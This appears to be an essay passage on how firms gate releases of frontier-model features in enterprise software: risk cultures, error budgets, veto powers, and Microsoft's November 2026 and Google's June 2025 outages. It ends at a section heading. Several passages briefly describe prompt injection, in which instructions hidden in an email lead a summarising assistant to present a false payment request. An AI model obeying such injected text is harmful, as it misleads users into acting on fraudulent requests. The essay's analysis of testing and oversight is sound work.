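# Who can stop a release: conflicting risk cultures in firms that build frontier AI into enterprise software

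## How frontier models enter enterprise software, and who inside the firm judges the risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Many people first encounter one at work, in software their employer bought years earlier. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple and other established software and cloud firms have added frontier models to products that hospitals, banks and governments already depend on.

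Several groups inside an incumbent look at a new AI feature before customers get it. Product managers want to release it. Reliability engineers want the service to stay up, security engineers look for ways to attack it, and reviewers in an AI safety or "responsible AI" office look for harm the model itself might do. If they disagree about whether the feature is ready, it matters who has the power to stop the release.

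### What it means to embed a model

An embedded model works inside another product, on the data that product already holds, so the user does not have to paste anything into a separate chatbot. Google builds its Gemini assistant into the Android operating system, where it can answer questions about whatever is on the phone's screen. The best-known example in an office suite is Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts and edits in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams. In its round-up of new features for November, Microsoft (2026) announced that users could now edit full Office files without leaving the Copilot app.

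Cloud platforms sell AI models for use in other companies' software. Developers at those companies use Microsoft's platform, Foundry, to build applications on models from Microsoft and outside suppliers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published in September, sorts the company's technology into layers, with models at the base, platforms such as Foundry above them and applications such as Copilot on top. A fault in a model can therefore appear in many products at once, including those from firms that never dealt with the model's maker.

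Copilot is harder for a customer to give up than a stand-alone chatbot because it reads the customer's mail, files and calendars through accounts and permissions that the customer has already set up. Microsoft advertises this as a convenience. When it brought Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks such as sending email and booking meetings, to US government customers in November 2026, it promised them "no new trust model to adopt". To switch to a rival assistant, a customer would have to grant the same access again, carry out a security review, sign a contract and retrain staff, and the new assistant would be no help if the mail service itself went down. Customers who keep Copilot can also lose features if they refuse one supplier's model. In *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a notice to customers, Microsoft let administrators (the people at a customer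 organisation who control which features its staff can use) turn down models that run on OpenAI's own servers, but warned that some Copilot features might then be unavailable.

### From idea to general release

Suppose an established software firm wants to add an assistant that summarises a company's email. Each morning, the assistant reads the new messages in every employee's inbox and writes a paragraph on who wants what, and by when. The feature is hypothetical, but its release gates follow what Microsoft and Google have published about their own practice. A release gate is a check that a model, feature or code change must pass before it reaches users.

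The process starts with model review, in which someone judges whether the chosen model is fit for the job. If the incumbent trained the model, its staff can test it without safety filters and then with them, as Microsoft did with its image generator MAI-Image-1. They can inspect less of a supplier's model, and contracts matter more. Microsoft's adoption of Anthropic's Claude was uneven. Claude became an option in certain Copilot features in September 2025, under Anthropic's own terms. *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, said the capability looked "rushed out". In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under its data protection terms. In February the rollout of Claude in one feature, the Researcher agent, was running late, and Microsoft's *Coming Soon* notice attributed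 the delay to "additional validation".

Privacy and security review comes next. The assistant must show employees only what they may already read. It could also be tricked into obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, an attack peculiar to language models and known as prompt injection. At Microsoft, a product team answers a short set of factual questions about its feature, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The company put nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026, about 48 a week. It also ran more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, where a system might affect someone's legal status, safety or human rights. An assistant that only summarises might avoid that second review. One that also sent replies probably would not, since Cowork's ability to act for the user qualified it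 for that review. Microsoft did not say alongside these figures how many features reviewers refused or delayed.

Internal testing follows. Microsoft's support pages describe a series of rings: the team that built the feature uses it first, then everyone who works on Microsoft 365, then all of Microsoft. This catches many problems, but it may miss some that would appear in a hospital, for example, because a hospital's email is very different from a software company's.

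Customers who volunteer then get a preview. Microsoft runs its previews through a programme called Frontier, where Cowork spent about three months, from late March to June 2026. Some new functions of Copilot Workspaces, a shared area for teams, entered Frontier in November 2026, with worldwide release due in December.

After preview, the firm widens access by staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of users or servers first and expanding if nothing breaks. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter in its handbook for reliability engineers, sets out the routine for new server software. Engineers install it on a few machines in one data centre and watch for problems. If they find none, they install it on every machine there, watch again, and then install it globally. They call the first machines canaries, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. If a problem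 appears on a canary, the installation tool automatically restores the old version. Firms can also stage by user, and Microsoft's release notes for Copilot (2026) describe features reaching some users in each customer organisation before the rest. Staging aims to limit the blast radius, the number of users or systems a single failure can affect, but it works only if somebody notices the failure while the group is still small.

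At general availability the feature is open to every eligible customer. An organisation that wants more time can put some or all of its staff on deferred release, which holds features back for 30 days from the start of the standard rollout. Microsoft's *Release options FAQ* limits this to major features that the company has marked as deferrable. In practice, standard users test the feature for deferred users during those 30 days. If Microsoft finds a fault in that time, it pauses the rollout and may remove the feature from those who have it, and the deferred users never see it.

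### Why a model fits these gates badly

Ordinary software testing relies on repeatable results. An engineer specifies an input and the expected output, then runs the test, which passes or fails. It should keep passing until someone changes the code or the environment it runs in. Real systems are less predictable, and Google's engineers concede that they can hardly work out from first principles how a service will behave under overload, though they can at least measure whether it failed.

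A model may summarize the same email in two different ways, and both summaries may be fine. Testers have no single right answer to check against, so they sample the outputs and grade them, by hand or with a second model. Microsoft calls modern AI systems "inherently probabilistic" and accepts that this makes comprehensive, consistent safety testing difficult. Its researchers also found significant gaps in validity in common measures for red teaming, where a firm's testers attack its own system to find faults, and in tests where one model grades another's work.

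Samples also miss rare errors. Microsoft reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand as one of its tests of MAI-Image-2, its second image generator. Suppose the email assistant makes a grave error in one of every 10,000 summaries. Testers who read 2,000 summaries would have about an 82% chance of seeing no grave errors (0.9999 to the power of 2,000). With ten million users each getting one summary a day, the assistant would make about a thousand grave errors daily.

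Once the feature is live, the usual measures of reliability may not capture those errors. A service level objective is a firm's internal target for how often a service must work, such as 99.9% of the time. A service level agreement is a contractual promise of availability to customers, who are owed credits if the firm misses it. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, from the same handbook, says that a target with no explicit consequence for missing it is almost certainly an objective. Even an agreement may pay out less readily than customers expect. Microsoft 365 was up 99.526% of the time in the first quarter of 2026, which did not oblige Microsoft to pay, even though it was the lowest figure since 2013 in the records behind Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low*.

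Both kinds of promise usually concern whether the service answers and how fast, so an assistant that quickly returns an invented payment deadline can still meet them. Google's engineers write that correctness matters for every system, but that ensuring it is usually not the reliability team's job because it tends to depend more on the data than on the infrastructure. That division of labour made sense for a search index or a mail server, but with a language model it can leave no one responsible for the most common kind of failure. Microsoft's *Explain service level agreement (SLAs) concepts* describes commitments on uptime and connectivity, which a wrong summary does not breach. *SRE in the Age of AI*, a trade article on devops.com, says that a model's mistakes may not trigger an alert until they have done significant damage.

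The underlying model can also change after a feature has passed every review. Microsoft (2025) told customers in December 2025 that GPT-5 had become Copilot's default. The following month it planned to move declarative agents, the assistants that customers configure with their own instructions, to GPT-5.1, and its notice required no action from administrators. Instructions that a bank had tested on one model would then run on the next. The pace picked up later in the year. Microsoft's product roadmap lists GPT-5.6 on 9 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A later version adds Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, and the November edition adds Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. The gaps between these dates are 54, 21 and 50 days. Somebody has to review each added model, even when it does not replace a default.

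Old rules of thumb can let a change of model through with little review. By 2008, Google's launch reviewers used an almost trivial checklist for low-risk launches, such as a feature that added no new server programs and less than 10% more traffic. Replacing the model behind an email assistant could meet both conditions while changing every sentence the assistant writes. Google may well have closed this gap since then. Beyer, Jones and colleagues have completely rewritten the handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, and the new edition covers the impact of AI.

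Rollback, or returning a system to an earlier version after a change causes trouble, also gets harder. Engineers can do it quickly when they hold the old version and it still works with the rest of the system. If a supplier runs the model, the supplier holds the old version and may have retired it. Instructions the team has since tuned for the new model may also work poorly with the old one. Switching the whole feature off is easier, and Google's engineers build in such switches before launch, but neither step reverses a payment that someone has already made because of a false summary.

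### Four risk cultures

People then have to judge the evidence that the gates produce. The term "risk culture" is borrowed from banking. The Financial Stability Board (2014), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, uses it for an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk awareness, risk-taking and risk management. The board accepted that there is no single definition and pointed to an earlier one from a bankers' association, quoted in Risk magazine, which roughly describes risk culture as the norms and traditions that determine how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on its risks. Both definitions cover a whole institution, but in a large software firm it is more useful to look at smaller groups, because two teams working side by side can interpret the same test result in opposite ways. Risk culture here means the shared habits by which a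 group decides which risks count, what evidence is enough and what to do when unsure. People disagree about whether such habits cause failures or whether incentives and complexity do.

The table draws four of these cultures as types. Real engineers mix them and change jobs between them.

| Culture | What its members count as a loss | Evidence that persuades them | What they do when unsure | What they fear more |
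|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product growth | Customers who go to a rival | Usage, sales, customer requests | Ship to a few users and learn | Shipping late |
| Reliability engineering | Outages and slow service | Measurements from live traffic, past failures | Slow the rollout and keep a way back | Shipping badly |
| Security | Stolen data, or an attacker in control | A working attack; one is enough | Assume an attacker will find it, and restrict access | Shipping a feature badly, or a security fix late |
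| AI safety or responsible AI | Harm to people from what the model writes or does | Evaluations, red teaming, outside experts | Narrow the use or the audience, and test again | Shipping badly |

The four would disagree about the same file on the email assistant, such as this invented one. After a month of preview, 70% of users open their summary every day. The service has answered 99.95% of requests, above its target of 99.9%. Graders found that 3 summaries in 100 left out or misstated something important. Testers who hid instructions in emails got a false payment request into the summary in 2 of 200 tries. The firm's annual conference is three weeks away.

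The product manager wants to ship. Product teams exist to "build products, ship features, and delight customers", according to O'Reilly's *Organizational Change Management in SRE*, a chapter in a workbook on Google's reliability practice, and 70% daily use seems to show that customers are pleased. Three errors in 100 may also be better than a tired employee manages when skimming 80 messages. Delay puts a firm at a real disadvantage in this market. Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, told *Fortune* that "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," as quoted in IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*. Conferences also impose deadlines that reviewers did not choose. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, presented Copilot's Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code on 17 November, in time for the company's own event. Google's launch handbook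 treats the problem as routine and suggests preparing a spare slide that promises the feature "over the next days".

The reliability engineer sees that the service beats its objective and still has some error budget (the amount of failure the objective permits) left. The engineer's main concern, which nobody else noticed, is that every inbox requests its summary at eight in the morning. Google's engineers warn about this kind of synchronised load and recommend that each client pick its time at random. If that is fixed, and the release has an off switch and a staged rollout, the engineer would probably approve it. The engineer would not count the 3% of summaries that are faulty unless correctness is part of the objective.

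Reliability engineers can speed up releases as well as block them. Google's Launch Coordination Engineers audit launches before they happen and sign off on those they judge safe, and the firm rewards them for putting reliability first. But Google set up this full-time team in 2004 partly because inexperienced reliability engineers were too cautious, and it told the team to speed launches up. One member took 350 launches through its launch checklist in three and a half years. Google at one point required a vice president's approval for each new question on the checklist because, according to the handbook, engineers tend to go around checks they find too burdensome, especially when a deadline is close.

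A security engineer treats 2 successful attacks in 200 attempts as a failed test. An attacker can send a million emails for almost no money, and a 1% success rate would put a false payment request in front of ten thousand people. Security staff at Microsoft grade the severity of AI flaws on a written scale called the "bug bar". The company's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. In one incident, outside researchers showed that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the expected trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched over 90 million log entries, reported no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the logging. A product manager might call that a near miss, but to a security engineer the missing trace was itself a loss, because a customer who relied on the audit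 log alone could not have known whether anyone had got in. The security engineer's verdict on the email assistant is to hold it, or to ship it without links and payment details until the attack stops working.

The AI safety reviewer focuses on a figure the reliability engineer passed over, the three errors in every 100 summaries. Across ten million users, that is 300,000 faulty summaries every morning, and the average doesn't show where they fall. They may cluster in Portuguese, for example, or in messages between a clinic and its patients. This reviewer is more willing than the others to make a product less useful for the sake of caution. When Microsoft's testers found that MAI-Image-1 sometimes put children into pictures where the user had not asked for any, the team tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. Microsoft opened Copilot Health, which answers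 medical questions, only to selected US adults at first, because those were the people it had studied before release. Similar caution with the email assistant would mean leaving hospitals out of the first release and grading several thousand more summaries, sorted by language and by trade. That would take about two months, too long for the conference in three weeks.

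## Permitted downtime, and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Of the four people judging the email assistant, the reliability engineer can rely most on arithmetic. Google's site reliability engineering (SRE) teams agree with developers in advance how much a service may fail and what happens to releases once it reaches that limit. In November 2026 most Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email, some for almost a day, and that outage is a hard case for any such agreement.

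### The error budget and who enforces it

An error budget assumes that some failure is acceptable. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, concluded that 100% is the wrong target for nearly any service, as Google speakers explained in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. The last fraction of a percent is very expensive, and a customer on a patchy phone connection won't notice it. The error budget is the gap between the objective and 100%, and teams can spend it on risky releases, among other things.

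Permitted downtime is one minus the availability objective, multiplied by the length of the period. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% allows 0.001 × 43,200, or 43.2 minutes of downtime. At 99.99% the allowance is 4.3 minutes, which could run out before an engineer woken by an alarm starts work on the problem. Teams can count failed requests instead of minutes, which gives busy hours more weight. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and, at 99.9%, may fail 1,000 of them.

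Thurgood's policy, an appendix to one of Google's SRE books, is written for an example game whose developers release new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service meets its objective again. Changes to data also count as releases, which matters for Google's own outage in 2025. The reasoning is that changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so a service that stops changing should fail less. Google (2018) called a freeze on new features the "canonical response" to a run of bad releases, but added that teams can see it as a last resort.

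The halt applies whatever used up the budget, but the cause determines what developers do in the meantime. If their own bug used it up, they must work on reliability. If the cause was a company-wide network fault, or a failure in the service of another team that has frozen its own releases, they may keep building features but can't yet release them. Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment, though a product manager with a deadline might see it as one.

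In a set of worked scenarios, Google Cloud described how the reliability team enforces the limit. Automated alerts first warn the team that an objective is at risk. If the engineers can't protect it alone, they ask the developers for help. If the 30-day budget then runs out and nobody has found the root cause, the reliability team blocks releases. Thurgood's policy is stricter, because a spent budget stops releases even when the cause is known. Under that policy, disputes about the calculation or the required action go to the chief technology officer.

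Reliability engineers like error budgets because they don't have to win the argument for a freeze afresh each time. GitLab hosts other companies' software projects. Its policy, *Engineering Error Budgets*, quotes Google's handbook as saying that the budget provides a "clear, objective metric" of how unreliable a service may be. The metric is objective once people have chosen the target. If a product team persuades its colleagues to lower the target from 99.9% to 99.5%, its monthly downtime allowance rises from 43 minutes to 216, and it may never face a freeze.

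Firms also freeze changes during an incident, regardless of the budget. When Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in October 2025, the company blocked further configuration changes to stop a faulty one from spreading, then restored the last good configuration in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Few people object to a freeze while the service is down, but a budget freeze is harder to defend because it continues after the service is restored, when the product team wants to move on.

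### The outage of 12 and 13 November

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, is the firm's final written account of the outage. It attributes the outage to a latent defect in Windows, meaning a fault that goes unnoticed until particular conditions trigger it. The defect affected the network gateway servers used by Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook. It was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses, so ordinary Windows machines did not have it. When load rose, the affected servers stopped responding.

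A fix for the gateways introduced the defect in July. Microsoft saw no effect for more than three months after the fix began rolling out, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), which drew on the firm's preliminary report. Laboratory tests did little to reveal the defect because the newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

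Then, on a Thursday, North American use reached its daily peak while planned maintenance had some capacity out of service and traffic from Teams had shifted onto the Exchange Online gateways. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), summarising the preliminary report, put the loss of gateway capacity at 14%. That loss alone would give each remaining server about 16% more work. Microsoft maintains that the combination of conditions was within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect.

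The service's own safety mechanism spread the failure. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones around the world. This works well when a server fails for reasons unrelated to load, but here load caused the failures, so the extra traffic made healthy servers fail too. Suppose ten servers share a load equally. If one fails, each of the other nine carries 11% more. Once five have failed, each remaining server carries double its original load, and a defect that appears under load is much more likely to appear there too. According to Slashdot's summary, more than 80% of the affected gateway servers went down. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries.

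Most users could not open their mailboxes or Copilot, and most Copilot prompts failed or timed out. Copilot Cowork might still respond, but it could not reach mail or calendars in Exchange Online. Teams and SharePoint recovered earlier because their engineers moved traffic off the failing gateways. Microsoft's mail filter was also slower to remove malicious messages after delivery, and some users who clicked a link may have seen an option to skip the safety check.

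Repair was slow because engineers had to identify a defect that was months old, then restart each affected server in a very large fleet twice, once before applying the fix and again to activate it. The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultancy's summary of the final report. Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November. Not everyone was offline throughout, and Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, gives the downtime as just under a day "for some".

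The final report is not quite consistent about the damage. Microsoft states in the summary that no mail was lost, but acknowledges further down that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and that the senders received failure notices. The company did not reveal how many messages expired, according to a Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

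Microsoft's promised repairs run into 2027, and 365Fanatic points out that some have no date yet. Microsoft's first notice reached customers about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began, and the company plans better automated notices by the end of 2026.

Microsoft found no evidence of malicious activity in the outage and wrote that AI tooling did not cause the change. Outside experts disagree about the deeper causes, but by the company's account this was an ordinary server failure under load. It should not count as a failure of embedded AI, although Copilot was among the services affected.

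The November outage does bear on how reliability work competes with a firm's other priorities, because Microsoft had already been warned. On 22 and 23 January 2026, another Microsoft 365 outage lasted 9 hours and 50 minutes. The preliminary cause was high load while maintenance had reduced capacity in part of the North American infrastructure, according to a notice posted by Excel Micro (2026). In *MO1221364* (2026), its message to customers about that incident, Microsoft promised to review load thresholds and its incident response. Ten months later, reduced capacity and heavy North American load coincided again. A January review could not have found the defect behind the November outage, which was introduced in July, but stricter limits on how much traffic a gateway accepts might still have contained it.

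### Code Red

Internal memos seen by Reuters give a less flattering account of the people involved than the public report, which covers the technical failure. *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), the Reuters story carried in Claims Journal, reports that Microsoft declared a "Code Red", its most urgent internal alert. Jason Henderson, the president of M365 Core, told staff that so many customers had never been without email for so long, and that this was now the team's "highest priority work". He would hold daily meetings with the leaders of the group responsible for the services underneath Microsoft 365, as well as weekly reviews.

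Amanda Silver, a corporate vice president, described a "fog of war" in a separate memo. Responders had exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats and struggled to track which explanations they had ruled out and what they had decided. The diagnostic data they needed was scattered across several internal systems. The outage had also partly disabled Teams, which they were using to coordinate.

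Silver outlined five workstreams, focused on shedding load, partitioning traffic and recovering faster. A server that sheds load refuses some requests so it can keep answering the rest. Partitioning traffic by geography would keep an overload in North America from reaching servers in Japan. Both measures address how the failure spread, and they would help even if another latent defect turned up.

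Microsoft also set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour, about 24 times faster than in November. An hour-long outage that took everyone offline would still break a 99.9% objective for the month, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. In an earlier memo, Henderson gave another one-hour target for the most urgent security issues, covering the time from detection to safe worldwide deployment of a patch. One recent urgent fix had taken five to six days. Neither target leaves much time to observe a fix on a small group of servers before deploying it to the rest.

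The company plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on system health more quickly. This seems sensible given the 11 chats and scattered records, and because reading data is less risky than changing a live server. But the agents would have to run on systems that stay up during an outage, and Copilot mostly went down in this one. They could also give a tired engineer a convincing but wrong explanation, which matters because the November repair was held up by the work of identifying the defect.

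A Code Red looks something like an error budget freeze. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) quotes Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that engineering projects unrelated to the goal "are frozen" during a Code Red. Agarwal was explaining the term, and Reuters reported no halt to product releases at Microsoft. When asked about the memos, a spokesperson told Reuters that teams were working around the clock to apply the lessons and that leadership was making this the top priority.

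A manager declares a Code Red after the damage and can call it off, whereas an error budget is supposed to take effect earlier and without anyone's permission. Had Microsoft followed Thurgood's policy with a 99.9% objective, the January outage would have stopped releases of the affected services for about four weeks, and the November outage would have stopped them until about 11 December. The freeze would have covered Copilot, because it also failed. On 17 November, four days after service returned, Microsoft presented its new Copilot features on schedule. Thurgood's policy would have allowed the presentation, since it was not a release, but Microsoft would have had to wait to release the features.

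The rolling window also has a weakness, as the worked dates show. The length of the freeze barely depends on the size of the failure, because outages of two hours and 24 hours both overspend the four-week budget and both drop out of the calculation four weeks later.

### Ten years of acceptable failures

At one Code Red review Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president whose responsibilities include Copilot, said that the part that failed had used up "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The quotation is third-hand, from Silver's memo as reported by Claims Journal. It comes without the objective used in the calculation, but one can be inferred by working backwards.

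The outage lasted 1,430 minutes, or 0.027% of the about 5.26 million minutes in ten years. It would therefore use up ten years of budget at an objective of about 99.97%, but only 2.7 years at 99.9%. The table shows how much the number of years depends on the objective.

| Objective | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in a year | Years of budget used by 1,430 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
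| 99% | 432 minutes | 87.7 hours | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.8 hours | 2.7 |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 4.4 hours | 5.4 |
| 99.97% | 13 minutes | 2.6 hours | 9.1 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 53 minutes | 27 |

These calculations simplify by assuming that every user was cut off for all 1,430 minutes. Access was partial or intermittent in places, and some users got their mail back earlier. If on average half of all requests failed, the outage would be equivalent to 715 minutes of total downtime, and an objective that allowed that much over ten years would be nearly 99.99%. Counting requests can also make the outage larger, because people send most of their work email on about 260 days a year, and this outage took up the equivalent of one of them. If all the traffic fell on those days and every request failed, the outage would use up 3.8 years of budget at 99.9%.

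So the remark is plausible if Microsoft's internal availability objective for this component is between roughly 99.96% and 99.99%. That would be reasonable for a gateway that so many other services depend on, because a product can hardly be more available than the parts it needs. If a service needed five parts that each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, it would be up about 99.5% of the time.

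Taken literally, the remark also shows where budgets stop being useful. If a component has used up ten years of permitted failure, a month of reliable service cannot make up for it, and no firm would freeze releases until 2036. For failures of this size, the budget can show that a firm has a serious problem, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it.

### Google Cloud's outage of June 2025

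Google, which invented the error budget, has also had an outage that its staged rollout failed to prevent. On 12 June 2025 many of its cloud services began returning errors around the world. *Google Cloud incident* (2025), from the tracking site Pingoru, gives the duration as 7 hours and 27 minutes. If that counted as total downtime, it would use up more than ten months of the error budget for a 99.9% availability target. The caveat about Microsoft's outage applies here too, because customers' existing servers and data streams largely kept running, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. The failures were mostly in the interfaces that customers use to inspect, change or repair them.

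According to Google's incident report, which the ticketing company Ventrata copied onto its status page, the fault was in Service Control, a system that checks whether each request is within the customer's quota and permitted by policy. On 29 May, Google's engineers added a feature for extra quota checks. They released the new version region by region, as their procedures require. Nothing broke, because the faulty code would run only when someone made a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

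Two weeks later, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields by mistake, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, according to the report quoted by the developer and blogger Willison (2025). Service Control crashed in every region at once because it had no code to handle the error that the blank fields caused. When it restarted, it read the same fields and crashed again.

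The engineers had taken one precaution, building a "red-button" to turn off the new policy checks. They had not put the feature behind a flag, a switch that lets a firm turn on new code gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Google admitted that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging", as quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

Google and Microsoft had both released their software carefully and waited, Google for two weeks and Microsoft for more than three months. The conditions that would have revealed each fault didn't occur during the rollout. A staged rollout tests a change only under the conditions that occur during its stages, and if the dangerous ones don't occur, every stage looks healthy. How far a failure spreads then depends on how the system behaves later. Google's policy data and Microsoft's traffic both crossed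 regional boundaries automatically.

Google's case is better evidence about release gates than Microsoft's. Thurgood's example policy had counted data changes as releases seven years earlier, but in June 2025 Google sent the data that crashed its program everywhere in seconds, although it had released the program itself in stages. The lack of a feature flag also suggests a weak gate. Google knew about flags and described them in its report as a way to catch such problems, but the feature reached every region without one. An error budget could not have stopped the release on 29 May, because a budget restricts releases only after failures have happened, and this feature had not yet failed.

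### A budget for wrong answers

The hypothetical email assistant exceeded its 99.9% availability target even though 3 in 100 of its summaries were faulty. Counting each faulty summary as a failed request would bring these errors under the error budget, and the request-counting version of Google's formula allows this. But under the existing target, the assistant would then have 30 times the permitted number of failures every month, so releases would never resume.

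A better proposal is to set a separate objective for quality. The firm might aim for 97% of summaries to contain no important error, and for no more than one in 10,000 to contain a grave one, such as an invented payment deadline. Each kind of error has its own budget, so that a rise in dangerous summaries doesn't go unnoticed among clumsy but harmless ones. The firm grades a sample of live summaries every day and compares the error rates with the budgets.

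Measuring the rate of faulty answers is much harder than measuring downtime, because someone has to read the answers. If graders read 1,000 summaries and find 30 faulty, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, which isn't precise enough to tell whether the assistant has kept to a 3% budget. The rate of grave errors is even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that they occur no more than once in 10,000 summaries, graders would have to read about 30,000 and find none. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, and the graders would be reading other people's private email.

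A second model could do the grading quickly and at low cost. Suppose it catches 80% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. In a batch of 1,000 with 30 faulty summaries, it would flag 24 of those and about 19 good ones. The apparent error rate would be 4.3%, and the reliability team would halt releases even though the true rate, 3%, was exactly on target. Thurgood's policy covers a simple version of this problem, with separate provisions for errors that should have been counted but weren't and for errors that were counted but harmed no user. The team can correct for the grader's mistakes if people check part of its work, but the grader's accuracy may change whenever the grader or the assistant's model changes.

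Freezing releases reduces downtime because changes cause most outages, but a language model makes mistakes even when nobody has changed anything. If the assistant has a steady error rate of 4% against a budget of 3%, a freeze will keep it at 4% and may delay a better model that would reduce it. Thurgood's exemption for urgent repairs could let the new model through, but then the freeze would block almost nothing. It would be more useful for the firm to reduce what the assistant does, for example by showing links to the important messages instead of a summary, or by switching the assistant off for the groups in which errors cluster.

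A budget does fit the period just after a change of model. If errors rise from 3% to 5% on the day a new version arrives, the new version is the likely cause, and going back to the old one should help, provided the supplier still offers it. A sample of a few thousand is enough to detect a difference that large. An incumbent that replaces its default model several times a year has good reason to at least compare error rates before and after each change.

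The AI safety reviewer would still object that a budget of one grave error in 10,000 permits a thousand a day, and would want to know who receives them. The firm could set a separate budget for Portuguese speakers or for clinics, but smaller groups have fewer summaries to grade. The security engineer would reject any budget for successful attacks. Ordinary faults occur more or less at random, whereas an attacker who finds a working trick will repeat it until someone stops them, and may direct every attack at one company's finance department.

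Some errors also come to light too late to count against the budget. An hour of downtime is counted within the hour, but if a summary gives the wrong date for cancelling a contract, the customer may not find out until the supplier's next invoice arrives two months later. By then the four-week window has closed, the firm appears to have stayed within its budget for that period, and it has probably released the next version.

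## What it means to hold a veto over a release

An error budget can stop releases only after a service has failed. To stop the email assistant before it reaches its first users, a person or committee has to refuse to release it, and that refusal has to stand even when a product manager with a conference in three weeks pushes back. Many reviewers who can object have much less power than this, though people often call their objections vetoes.

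### Veto and its weaker relatives

A veto is the power to stop a release that others want, and it holds unless a named superior overrides it. A reviewer who objects to a feature that the product team has already given up on isn't using a veto, because nobody wanted the release. A reviewer also has no veto if the product manager can set the objection aside. The table lists five different powers for the AI safety reviewer, who wants to keep the email assistant out of hospitals for now.

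| Power | What the reviewer can do | How the product manager can still ship |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend leaving hospitals out | Ignore the recommendation |
| Sign-off | Give or withhold an approval that the release needs | Obtain the approval |
| Veto | Stop the hospital release | Persuade the reviewer, or the superior named in the rules |
| Delay | Hold the release for a fixed time, such as two weeks | Wait |
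| Switching off | Turn the assistant off in hospitals after release | Ship first, since this power applies only afterwards |

Sign-off is a veto only if the approver is free to refuse. An approver whose job is only to check that the forms are complete can't object to what they describe, and if the rules count five days of silence as approval, a busy reviewer will approve releases without reading them. A veto can also exist without any sign-off. A head of security might have the right to stop any release but no right to be told about releases in advance, and could then stop only the ones they happened to hear about.

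Unlike a delay, which ends on a set date, a veto lasts until its holder is satisfied or a superior steps in. In practice, a long delay can also stop a release. If the email assistant missed the conference, the product manager might drop the hospital version altogether.

The power to switch a feature off after release comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a false summary. It is also harder to use than a veto before release, because the reviewer has to take away something that customers may have paid for and built into their work, rather than ask a product team to wait.

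### A test of four questions

Four questions establish how much power a reviewing body has:

1. Does a team have to ask the body before it ships?
2. Can the body say no?
3. Who can override it?
4. What happens to someone who ships without asking?

A team usually has to ask for review only if a release meets a condition, such as using a new model or reaching a certain level of capability, and somebody has to decide whether it does. If the product team decides, it can avoid review by calling the release an update, an experiment or a preview.

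Whether a body can stop a release depends on its record as well as its written powers. If reviewers have approved everything, they may have had no reason to refuse, or they may have known that a refusal would not stop the release. Even a large number of reviews would not show which explanation is right.

A safety reviewer can hold a veto even if an executive can override it. Somebody has to settle disputes, and a chief executive who overrules a reviewer in writing takes responsibility for what follows. The veto is much weaker if the person who hears the appeal also wants the release. For example, a vice president responsible for the product's sales will probably decide most close cases against the reviewers.

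A firm may dismiss employees who release software without the reviewer's approval, or withhold their bonuses. It can also set its deployment tools to reject any build that lacks that approval, just as a bank's software can reject a large payment until a second employee confirms it. Hardly anyone then has the chance to break the rule. Without such a block, the firm depends on someone discovering the violation and objecting to it.

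A firm's written rules may not match what happens when someone senior wants to ship, so each question needs two answers, one based on the rules and one based on what has happened in practice.

### The Deployment Safety Board

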